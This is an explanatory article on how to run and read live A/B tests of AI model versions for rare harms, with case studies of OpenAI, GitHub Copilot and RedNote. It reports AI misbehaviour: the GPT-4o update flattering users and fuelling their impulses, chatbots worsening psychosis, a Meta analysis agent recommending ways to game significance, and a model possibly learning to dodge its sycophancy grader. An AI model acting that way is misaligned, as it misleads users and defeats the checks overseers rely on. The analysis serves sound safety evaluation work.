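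Hospital data give a lower rate. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients and judged that a chatbot had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 of them, or 0.013 percent. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, notes that this may be an undercount, since chatbot use gets into the records only if someone asks about it. Detecting a 20 percent rise from this rate would take 3.3 million users per arm, and the rise would again harm about 86 extra people during the test.

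Testing only high-risk users does not help much either. If a company could identify a group in which 7 percent would be harmed under A, it would need only 5,700 people in each arm, but about 80 of them would be harmed by the switch to B. Keeping vulnerable people out of the test is also difficult. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in 61 percent of the Vanderbilt cases the patient was in a first episode of psychosis, so a screen for earlier episodes would have missed these patients.

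A larger control arm does help, because its users stay on the version they already had. With ten control users for every user of B, the treatment arm can shrink to 364,000 people, with 51 extra people harmed. A large service can do this with little extra effort, since everyone outside a randomly drawn treatment arm can serve as a control. Even with an unlimited control group, the test would still expose about 336,000 people to B and harm 47 extra people.

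### Harms that do not appear in the test

If a company monitors *n* users for a terrible outcome and sees no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. This "rule of three" follows from the chance of seeing no cases, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true rate. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*.

So if none of 616,000 users experiences a given harm in a week, the weekly rate could still be about 1 in 205,000. Among 900 million users, that would be nearly 4,400 people a week. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) argues that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent at the scale on which people use these models. A small test can miss these events too, and only monitoring after release can catch them.

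### When a classifier does the counting

No company can have people read the conversations of 1.2 million users, so a classifier, usually another language model, has to find the harmful ones. Two numbers describe how good it is. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases it correctly leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the true rate *p* and the rate the classifier reports:

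reported rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

A classifier with 90 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity would flag 0.163 percent of users under version A, and about 60 percent of those flags would be false alarms. Under version B it would flag 0.176 percent. The real rise of 20 percent would therefore look like a rise of less than 8 percent, and detecting it would take about 1.7 million users per arm.

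| Sensitivity | Specificity | Users per arm | Extra people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 100 percent | 616,000 | 86 |
| 50 percent | 100 percent | 1.2 million | 173 |
| 90 percent | 99.9 percent | 1.7 million | 234 |
| 90 percent | 99 percent | 10.7 million | about 1,500 |

Missing half of real cases does less damage than wrongly flagging one harmless user in a thousand. But a company cannot simply make its classifier stricter. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of real cases.

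These figures are also per user, but developers often measure a classifier per message. If a user sends 50 messages a week and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, with independent errors, it has almost a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging that user at least once that week. Reaching 99.9 percent specificity per user would require about 99.998 percent per message.

Accuracy in the laboratory may not carry over to live traffic either. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) varied the share of harmful sentences in long texts and found that models' predictions skewed towards one class when the share was very low. The models in that study are now old, but a company should still test its classifier on long conversations with only a few worrying lines.

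So far the classifier has made the same mistakes in both arms, which weakens the signal without reversing it. Mistakes that differ between the arms can reverse it. Suppose B's writing style makes the classifier raise 8 false alarms per 10,000 users instead of 10. The classifier would then flag 0.156 percent of B's users, and B would look almost 5 percent safer than A while harming 20 percent more people.

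Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a failure of this kind when language models graded exam answers. Fiedler scores a judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with a single set of error rates, one comparison gave the wrong direction with high confidence. An A/B test of model versions also compares the outputs of two models, so a company needs to check the classifier separately on each version's conversations.

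### Human audits

Reviewers can do this by reading what the classifier flagged and a sample of what it did not flag. They should not know which version wrote the replies.

Reviewers' time is better spent on the flagged conversations. If they check every user the classifier flags and discard the false alarms, the test in the example needs about 685,000 users per arm instead of 1.7 million. They would have to review only about 2,300 users, and about 140 fewer people would suffer extra harm in the test.

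The sample of unflagged conversations shows what the classifier misses, and whether it misses more under one version. A plain random sample is nearly useless for this. If reviewers read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users and find no missed case, the classifier could still be missing cases in up to 0.03 percent of users, by the rule of three. It finds cases in 0.063 percent, so it could be missing about a third of the total. It is better to sample heavily from conversations the classifier almost flagged and lightly from the rest, then weight the results back to their true proportions.

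One can also estimate the classifier's error rates from a labelled sample and solve the equation above for the true rate. Lee and colleagues show how to do this and include the labelled sample's uncertainty in the result. For a rare harm, that uncertainty is very large relative to the effect. With 10,000 labelled harmless users, the estimated false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, more than twice the 0.014-point difference the test is meant to detect.

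*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives a milder example of the problem. An automatic scorer estimated the difference between two arms at 11.3 percentage points. Correcting for the scorer's errors reduced the estimate to 3.2, while the study's primary rater found a difference of 7.0. The corrected estimate could not be precise with only 48 labelled examples per arm. Most evidence for such corrections comes from outcomes much more common than rare harms. The simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), for example, use true rates from 10 to 90 percent.

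Human reviewers also make errors. Clinicians who rated replies in mental health conversations for OpenAI agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. Having two or three reviewers judge each case, with a rule for settling disagreements, would reduce random error but not a bias they all share.

### Many messages from one user

Counting messages instead of users overstates the evidence about a rare harm. Someone in a manic episode may send forty alarming messages in a night, and those are evidence about only one person. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania was 0.01 percent of messages. At that rate, a hundred million messages, which a company can easily collect, would include about 10,000 such messages, but possibly from far fewer people.

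A standard correction, the design effect, shows how much the repetition costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of messages per user and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike one user's messages are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 messages per user and a *ρ* of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so a million messages carry as much information as about 149,000 independent ones. The formula applies when all users write equally often, but in reality a few heavy users write a large share of the messages, which raises the design effect further.

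Counting each user once, as harmed or not harmed, avoids the problem at the price of some detail.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

Suppose a company tests versions A and B on 50,000 users each, and 35 people come to harm under A and 42 under B. The difference is far from significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) runs from 29 percent less harm under B to 69 percent more. If B really increased harm by 20 percent, a test of this size would miss it about seven times out of eight.

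*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that a non-significant result can occur when two methods are equivalent or when the test is too small to tell them apart. OpenAI published its live test of GPT-5.6 Sol without a sample size, which leaves the same ambiguity.

The remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. An ordinary test presumes that the versions are equal and looks for evidence against it. A non-inferiority test presumes that B is worse by an unacceptable amount and lets B through only if the data rule that out. It takes three steps:

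1. Before the test, fix a margin, the largest increase in harm that the company would tolerate.
2. After the test, calculate the difference between the arms and its 95 percent confidence interval.
3. Accept B only if the upper end of the interval lies below the margin.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that the third step is the same as a one-sided test at the 2.5 percent level. With a margin of 0.014 percentage points (20 percent of the rate under A) and 80 percent power, each arm needs about 560,000 users if the two versions are equally safe. Suppose 392 of A's users and 420 of B's are harmed. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, but B fails the non-inferiority test because the interval reaches 0.015 points.

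For comparisons of messages or conversations, *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) works out a non-inferiority test that allows for several observations of the same person.

Whether B passes now depends on the margin, which medical researchers set by what doctors could accept. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of antibiotics for children with pneumonia, in which lower doses and shorter courses passed if they were less than 8 percentage points worse. That margin would be far too wide for a harm that affects 0.07 percent of users, because B could harm over a hundred times as many people as A and still pass. Even the margin of 0.014 points would allow up to 126,000 additional cases in a service with 900 million weekly users. Choosing the margin is a moral decision as much as a statistical one, and a company that publishes the result of a non-inferiority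 test should publish the margin too.

Small increases in harm can also add up. If five updates in a row, about a year's worth for GPT-4o, each raised the rate of harm by 10 percent, every one could pass a large enough test with a 20 percent margin, but the last version's rate would be 61 percent higher than the original's. Comparing each new version with a fixed limit on the rate of harm, as well as with its predecessor, would prevent this.

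### Looking at the results before the end

The calculations so far assume that the company looks at the results once, after the planned number of users has gone through the test. Because users could be harmed, it will want to look every day, which causes too many false alarms, just as daily checks of the group sizes do. An analyst who checks five times at evenly spaced intervals, each time at the 5 percent level, has about a 14 percent chance of a false alarm. Johari and colleagues report that continuous checking can more than double the error rate within 10,000 observations. An analyst who never stops checking is certain to find a "significant" difference between two identical versions eventually.

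*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) describes two kinds of solutions. Group sequential tests allow a few planned looks at the data, each with a stricter cutoff. With five looks, a cutoff of about 1.6 percent at each keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent. The other kind allows a look at any time. Its p-values, which Johari and colleagues call "always valid", keep the chance of a false alarm below the chosen level no matter when the experimenter stops the test.

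A simple, made-up test of this second kind shows how that is possible. Two arms of equal size use versions A and B, and the test counts harmed users as they appear. If the versions are equally safe, each new case has a 1/2 chance of coming from B. If B doubles the rate of harm, that chance is 2/3. A score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 4/3 for each case under B (2/3 divided by 1/2) and by 2/3 for each case under A (1/3 divided by 1/2). The test stops if the score reaches 20.

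When the versions are equally safe, the score does not tend to grow. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone looks (a result called Ville's inequality). Twelve cases under B and one under A would trigger the alarm, with a score of 21, and so would 21 cases under B and seven under A.

The alarm comes sooner when B is more harmful, so fewer users are exposed to it. If B doubles the rate of harm, the alarm comes after roughly 55 cases on average, or 26,000 users per arm, compared with 34,000 for the fixed-size test. If B makes the harm five times as common, the alarm comes after about 18 cases, or 4,300 users per arm.

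This score assumes that B doubles the rate of harm. If B raised it by only 20 percent, the score would tend to fall and the test would probably never detect the increase. Johari and colleagues instead use a test that averages over many possible effect sizes, both small and large. In their simulations, misjudging the likely spread of effects by a factor of ten lengthened the average test by less than 5 percent.

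Companies use such methods routinely. A large commercial platform launched Johari's test in January 2015. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Adobe, checked on thousands of real experiments, that produces confidence intervals that remain valid however often the company looks at them. Allowing repeated looks makes the interval wider at any given moment, so a company that wants the same power has to plan for a longer maximum duration, even if most tests of bad versions end early.

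### Stopping for harm

The company should stop a test early if the data suggest harm, but run it to the planned end if the data look good. Stopping early for harm loses little, because users just go back to the old version, whereas the non-inferiority test needs the full sample. It may also make sense to accept more false alarms than usual. In the scoring test above, stopping at a score of 10 instead of 20 would raise the limit on false alarms to 10 percent and catch a bad version sooner. When a test stops at an alarm, though, the measured rise in harm will tend to exaggerate the true one, because an alarm is most likely when chance has inflated the measurement.

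Software companies have automated this for crashes and errors. Netflix first releases new software to a small group of devices in a "canary" test. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that continuous monitoring with automatic stopping has caught bugs quickly at Netflix and kept the worse version from reaching later users.

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes checks on every code and configuration change that enters production. As each change spreads in phases, software compares the machines that have it with a control group and usually restores the old version if a check fails. False alarms were the main operational problem, because engineers stop investigating a check that often fires for no reason. Over one year, Meta cut the false-positive rate from 12.1 to 2.7 percent, partly by letting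 engineers test a check on 30 days of past data before using it.

Meta's system lets engineers switch off a check for the smallest groups, where the numbers are too low to draw a conclusion. This is reasonable for error rates but would be troubling in a test for a rare harm, because the statistics would not protect the first people exposed to a new model. They need some other protection. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) allows for either sequential tests or fixed operational limits, set before deployment. Such a limit might pause the test after any conversation in which the model gave a suicidal user instructions for suicide. A reviewer who reads the conversation can often see what the model contributed, although one case proves nothing about rates, since some users of a large service will die by suicide under either version.

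It is less certain how well the methods carry over from software to AI models. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that the literature on canary tests concerns software judged by engagement or system measures, and that there has been little formal study of using them for models whose incoming data keep changing. Most harm from a conversation is also less clear and immediate than a software crash.

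### Many safety measures at once

A chat company will want to monitor more than psychosis. It might also track suicide, eating disorders, bad medical advice, emotional dependence and a dozen other harms. If it tests 20 independent measures at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one produces a false alarm is 64 percent. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests. Each measure is then tested at the 0.25 percent level, and the arms in the main example grow from 616,000 users to about 1.17 million.

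*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) shows that the right correction for multiple testing depends on the decision. The music service Spotify approves a change only if every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test. If a version causes an unacceptable loss on one metric, its chance of passing that metric's test is at most the significance level. The other tests can only make approval harder, so the significance level needs no correction.

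Each test needs more power as the number of guardrails grows. If each of ten guardrails has 80 percent power and they are independent, a perfectly safe version passes all of them only 11 percent of the time. Keeping the overall chance at 80 percent requires 98 percent power for each test, which roughly doubles the size of the arms, from 560,000 to about 1.15 million users. Spotify also tests separately whether any metric has clearly got worse, and runs quality checks such as the one for sample ratio mismatch.

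For safety measures, a strict correction against false alarms makes real harm easier to miss. A sensible compromise is to name a few grave outcomes in advance and test them without that correction. The company can treat results on the remaining measures as leads to check with more data before anyone acts on them.

Defining the harm and fixing the test dates in advance has become more important as analysis gets easier. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that helps Meta's staff analyse experiments. Some users asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result, or to justify removing an inconvenient date, and in some sessions the agent itself recommended similar tricks. Meta now audits sessions for them. In a safety test, the temptation would instead be to choose a definition of harm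 or a set of dates that makes a rise in harm disappear.

### Early signs and late harms

Because real harm is so rare and slow to appear, companies measure a proxy that is more common and appears earlier. The proxy is useful only if it rises and falls with the harm. If 1 percent of users get a reply that breaks a safety rule, detecting a 20 percent rise in that share takes about 43,000 users per arm instead of 616,000, and results are available within days.

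*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) sets out conditions for using a proxy in place of the real outcome. The paper studies whether language models can stand in for human participants in A/B tests, and it borrows its conditions from the theory of medical trials, where a drug's effect on blood pressure may stand in for its effect on strokes. First, the treatment must affect the real outcome only through the proxy. Once you know a user's proxy result and background, knowing which version they had should not help you predict whether they came to harm. Second, the relation between proxy and outcome must be the same where the company learned it and where the company applies it.

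A new model could easily violate both assumptions. For example, B might break fewer rules than A but be so warm and attentive that some users give up their friends for it. The proxy would improve while the harm grew, because the count of broken rules doesn't cover this kind of harm. Using real headline experiments, Persson and colleagues found that a language model's raw answers recovered only 39 percent of the effect on people. Calibrating the answers against human data closed the gap. But they conclude that researchers generally can't verify the assumptions for a new intervention without human outcomes, and that long-term outcomes make the problem harder.

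Harm that appears late is hard to detect even when a company measures the harm itself. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) simulates an experiment in which users join at different times and good outcomes arrive sooner under the new version but are smaller and fewer, so the new version looks better at first and worse later. Similarly, a model that only postponed harm would look safer in a short test. The paper's method gives intervals for the difference between versions so far, and these stay valid however often anyone checks them, but it does not predict outcomes that have yet to occur. In a real canary test, the method detected a rise in out-of-memory crashes almost immediately, but such crashes happen within minutes or hours, while a user's growing dependence on a model may take months to appear.

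The faster the rollout during such a delay, the more people are affected. Suppose a harm affects 0.07 percent of users under A, B doubles that rate, and cases appear three weeks after first use. If the company moves another 100,000 people to B each week, 300,000 will have started on B by the time the first cases can appear, and B will cause about 210 extra cases among them. A sequential test with no delay would have stopped B after fewer than 20 extra cases. When a harm is slow to appear, a longer pause between rollout steps can protect more people than a better statistical test.

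To detect harms that take months to appear, a company would have to keep a random group of users on the old version for months after everyone else has switched, and track both groups. That is expensive and conflicts with frequent releases. If a major update comes out about every ten weeks, a user who falls ill after half a year may have talked to three versions, and comparing two groups won't show which version caused the illness. The company could instead withhold several updates in a row from a random group and measure their combined effect, which would at least show whether its models were getting more harmful over the year.

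## Randomized comparisons of models in production

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after an A/B test. The company published an account of how this happened on 2 May, and the New York Times published another in November, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

OpenAI wanted this update to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check. The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled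 their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The new version did well in offline evaluations, and thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in the A/B test suggested that users liked it. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some of them worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy evaluation that could have settled the matter. OpenAI released the version because of the positive results, despite the testers' concerns, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

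The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began moving everyone back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### The New York Times report

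Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then gave these to some users in an A/B test. The winner was a version staff came to call HH. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI then sent HH to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said that HH felt off to them because it did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. The team opened an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, according to three employees, but OpenAI still released HH.

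The two accounts agree that good test results outweighed the testers' doubts, but they differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. If the employees' version is right, the team had identified sycophancy by name before the release, and the company overruled that specific warning.

OpenAI described the version restored by the rollback as more balanced, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was a version from late March called GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

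If GG was the control version, as seems likely, the test compared one flattering model with another. Even a good measure of sycophancy would have shown only how much worse HH was than GG. OpenAI would have needed a fixed limit to judge whether GG itself was acceptable.

### Why the test favoured the worse model

Neither account mentions a fault in the randomization or a shortage of users. The test probably measured its outcome correctly, since users did like HH more. But users can like a model more because it gives better answers or because it flatters them, and the test did not distinguish between the two.

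Suppose 60 percent of ratings are thumbs-up under the old version. The new version's better answers raise this by 1 point and its flattery raises it by 3, so it gets 64 percent. A test with ten times as many users would make the company more certain of the 4-point gain, but no better able to tell that most of it came from flattery.

OpenAI probably made this worse by adding thumbs ratings to the training and then using them to judge the result. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and testing, so the A/B test was not an independent check on the training.

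The company also picked the winner from several candidates. If flattery and helpfulness vary independently and by the same amount across candidates, and users reward both equally, then on average half of the winner's lead over a typical candidate comes from flattery.

OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But a longer test might not have helped. If flattery brings people back, the daily return rate could have looked even better after two months. The fault also appeared quickly, since users complained almost as soon as HH reached everyone. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it "has potential".

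Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that the people who hated HH were OpenAI's most vocal users. An average across all users can hide the reaction of a minority like this. Someone in a small test who finds the chatbot oddly gushing also doesn't know that thousands of others have the same version, and may dismiss the behavior.

OpenAI could have measured sycophancy directly by grading a small sample of replies. If, for example, 5 percent of GG's replies were sycophantic and 10 percent of HH's were, the standard sample-size formula shows that grading about 430 replies from each arm, each from a different user, would have given an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

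### GPT-5 and a direct measure of sycophancy

OpenAI made such a measurement for its next major model, GPT-5. The system card, published in August 2025, reports results from a random sample of replies in early A/B tests. GPT-5's fast model gave sycophantic replies 69 percent less often than the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less often among paying users. In an offline evaluation, where lower is better, the score fell 64 percent, from 0.145 to 0.052.

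The agreement between the live and offline results is encouraging, because the live sample included whatever people wrote, while the offline set used fixed messages that could draw out a bad response. But OpenAI calls the live figures preliminary, and it is hard to tell how precise they are because it does not report how many replies it graded, the margins of error, how accurate the grading was or how it assigned users. It also omits the rates themselves, so the 69 percent reduction could be a fall from 10 percent of replies to 3.1 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.31 percent.

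The sample size makes a large difference. If 5 percent of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, a measured fall of 69 percent would have these margins:

| Replies graded in each arm | 95 percent confidence interval for the fall |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46 to 82 percent |
| 10,000 | 63 to 74 percent |

Any of these would be a big improvement. But even with 10,000 replies per arm, the gap between free and paying users could easily be due to chance.

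OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring its answers for sycophancy and rewarding low scores. If the company used the same or a similar grader on the A/B test replies, the results may partly reflect the model having learned to avoid what that grader detects. The test would then have the same weakness as the HH test, though with a better measure. Human graders who did not know which model wrote each reply could have checked this, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it used any.

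### Rarer harms in later system cards

Sycophancy is common enough for a small test. In the same card OpenAI says that emotional dependence and mental distress are particularly hard to measure, partly because they seem to be rare. It tried three months later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives results from A/B tests for undesired replies on three sensitive subjects, comparing each new model with its predecessor:

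| Subject | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | Slightly better, low confidence | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | Worse, low confidence | Better, high confidence |
| Self-harm and suicide | No change, low confidence | Better, low confidence |

Five of the six results have low statistical confidence. OpenAI says the error bars are wide because bad replies on these subjects are extremely rare and its A/B tests are relatively small. Elsewhere it says that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

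On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Instant looked worse than the October version of GPT-5 in the live test and slightly worse offline. OpenAI released the model while investigating further, noting that it still did better than the August version. After the GPT-4o episode, the company had promised to block launches over behaviour problems based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results looked good. Both tests of GPT-5.1 Instant pointed to a decline, but neither difference was large, so whether the release broke that promise depends on how much evidence a block requires. A non-inferiority test with a published margin would have settled that question in advance.

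GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance in offline tests but, with high confidence, better in live use. Both results could be correct, because the offline set consists mostly of very long, difficult conversations that already contain bad replies by earlier models. A model might handle such conversations worse and still produce fewer bad replies in ordinary use.

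Offline and live results differed again in 2026, this time on the more dangerous subject of self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant in two kinds of offline self-harm evaluation, but that the company saw no increase in undesirable replies during "online experimentation". OpenAI gave no figures for the live result and said it would investigate. Five months later it reported the same pattern for GPT-5.6 Sol, again without figures.

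Some evidence suggests that the offline evaluations are a poor guide to typical use. Williams and colleagues looked at categories of misbehaviour whose rate in real traffic changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replaying ordinary conversations with the new model predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time. Testing with deliberately challenging prompts predicted it 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. So a worse score on hard prompts doesn't imply more bad replies in everyday use, though it may still mean worse replies for the few people whose conversations resemble those prompts.

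OpenAI has also used replay to estimate rates in its system cards. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results from offline evaluations unless it notes otherwise. For example, OpenAI replayed recent GPT-5.4 Thinking conversations with the new model and estimated that 0.056 percent of GPT-5.5's replies might break the harassment policy before any other safeguard acted.

OpenAI also replayed the conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, which works like an A/A test, and the rates differed from those in GPT-5.4's real traffic. OpenAI concludes that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. For fabricated facts, it suspects that removing personal details from the conversations creates false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other.

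Later cards continue in this direction. The chapters on safety, health and alignment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include a section on replaying the company's internal coding traffic, but no heading for live A/B tests. OpenAI's October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna also has no such heading among those on safe completions and health. This is only weak evidence that the company has stopped publishing such results, since the live finding for GPT-5.3 was a single paragraph under another heading.

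### GitHub Copilot's tests

Coding assistants are also tested on live users, and one such test involved the plan mode in Anthropic's Claude Code. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) gives an unusually full account of tests by Microsoft teams. Copilot suggests edits while a programmer types. The teams replaced the three models that produced these suggestions with one. They did this in two phases, first merging the two models that suggest changes to existing code, then adding the one that completes the current line.

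For each experiment, the teams drew a new random sample from the users of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, and divided it equally between the versions. Most tests ran for at least 7 days, some for 14 and the shortest for 5. None of the reported tests had a sample ratio mismatch. The teams compared twelve measures, including how many suggestions each user accepted or dismissed, how much accepted code remained after five minutes, and how quickly suggestions appeared.

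The tests found real regressions. When the teams removed the separate completion model without retraining its replacement, users accepted 22 percent fewer suggestions. The teams retrained the model to complete code better and tested it again, with these changes relative to the old system:

| Measure, per user | New model only | New model and adapted editor software |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | +2.9% (±7.5) | +4.4% (±7.4) |
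| Suggestions dismissed | +12.2% (±12.2) | −10.1% (±9.9) |
| Accepted code kept after 5 minutes | −11.6% (±7.8) | −2.4% (±6.0) |
| Time until a suggestion appears | −10.8% (±1.6) | −11.0% (±1.1) |

Both columns show results for the same model. In the first test, users dismissed more suggestions and kept less code. In the second, which changed how the editor displays suggestions, dismissals fell and the loss of code was no longer statistically significant. Much of this difference came from no longer showing ignored suggestions again in another form, which cut dismissals by 22 percent in a separate comparison. A company that tested the model only without the display changes would have reached the wrong conclusion about what users would experience.

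The tests also missed faults. In the second round of the first phase, two candidates met all the numerical criteria, but staff who tried them found that they made suggestions too often, duplicated code and put new lines in the wrong place. In one kind of error, a programmer adds a password field after the email field, and the model puts the matching line a few lines from where it belongs. Like OpenAI, the teams had to choose between good numbers and testers' objections, and they held the candidates back. They then built 19 test cases from failures like these and used them to screen later versions.

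Ordinary users were less help in spotting differences. The teams surveyed about 200 of the most active users in an internal test, and 25 replied. Three thought suggestions had improved and 22 noticed no difference, although they all knew they were in an experiment. With so few replies the survey proves little, but unlike most users, the testers who found the misplaced lines were looking for problems.

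Some of the successes are also uncertain. The model from the first phase passed with "no statistically significant regression", but dismissed suggestions rose by an estimated 16 percent, with a confidence interval from a fall of 3 percent to a rise of 35 percent. The teams' policy is to delay a release when the results are too uncertain to rule out a regression. On that measure, the model would have failed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 20 percent.

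The teams tried 24 candidates in all and did not correct for the number of comparisons. They acknowledge that using the same test to choose the best candidate and report its results can exaggerate its benefits. The 10 percent fall in dismissals shown in the table is no longer significant after a correction for the twelve measures.

The account also supports the case for live testing. Across the 20 experiments that ran to the end, the teams found no statistically significant relationship between offline scores and live results after correction. On one offline test, candidates with higher scores tended to have more suggestions accepted but also more dismissed, so the test may mainly have rewarded models for making more suggestions.

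None of the twelve measures concerns safety, so a suggested line of code with a security hole counts as a success if the programmer keeps it.

### RedNote's search assistant

RedNote, a Chinese social platform also called Xiaohongshu, has a search function that writes an answer from users' posts and web pages. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a new model for it and a live comparison with the old one. RedNote hashed user IDs into buckets and ran the arms at the same time, each on 10 percent of live traffic.

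The main measure was the share of sessions in which the user spent more than five seconds on the answer. It rose by 1.03 percent, and the share of users who immediately rephrased their search fell by 2.81 percent. Both changes were statistically significant.

These measures show whether users seemed satisfied, not whether the answer was right. Someone asked RedNote why a succulent had tumour-like bumps on its leaves. The old model correctly named the disease, anthracnose, but called it bacterial and recommended antibiotics, which do nothing against a fungus. A user who believed this would have spent more than five seconds reading and had no reason to search again, so the wrong answer would have counted as a success.

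RedNote therefore has a separate measure, the bad-case rate. Each day people read a sample of answers and count those with severe faults, such as safety risks or obvious fabrications. Of the four tests described here, this is the only one whose published account mentions people routinely checking live answers for serious faults. But Wu and colleagues give no figure in the text for either arm. They write only that the rate "remains at a minimal level", which doesn't show whether bad answers became more common.

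An audit of this kind may be too small to detect a difference. Suppose 0.5 percent of the old model's answers are bad and reviewers read 1,000 answers from each arm every day. To detect a 20 percent rise in that rate, to 0.6 percent, they would need about 86,000 answers from each arm, which would take nearly three months to read.

Wu and colleagues also tried to keep the model from trading accuracy for appeal during training. They multiplied a score for usefulness by a score for basic requirements such as factual grounding. If they had added the scores, a more appealing answer could have made up for a false claim. The protection is only partial, because an answer that completely fails one of the nine basic requirements and fully meets the other eight still keeps about 60 percent of its reward.

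### Engagement as an outcome

All three companies could assign users at random, and none reported a problem with the assignment. The outcomes they chose to measure determined what they could learn.

| Live test | Published outcomes | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Ratings, preferences, usage | Expert testers, whom OpenAI overruled |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Share of sycophantic replies | Offline evaluations |
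| Copilot, 2026 | Suggestions used, code kept, speed | Staff testing, which could block a release |
| RedNote, 2026 | Reading time, repeated searches | Daily human audit |

A spokesperson for OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether people return because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Engagement can reflect quality. When Copilot's users accepted 22 percent fewer suggestions, the new version was in fact worse. Engagement is most informative when people can soon tell whether they got good help, as a programmer can when the code runs or crashes, and least informative when they can't check the answer, like the owner of the sick plant, or when the fault itself is pleasant, like flattery.

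A safer model can also do worse on engagement. GPT-5 validated users less than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. If OpenAI had compared GPT-5 with HH on preference and daily return alone, HH might well have won.

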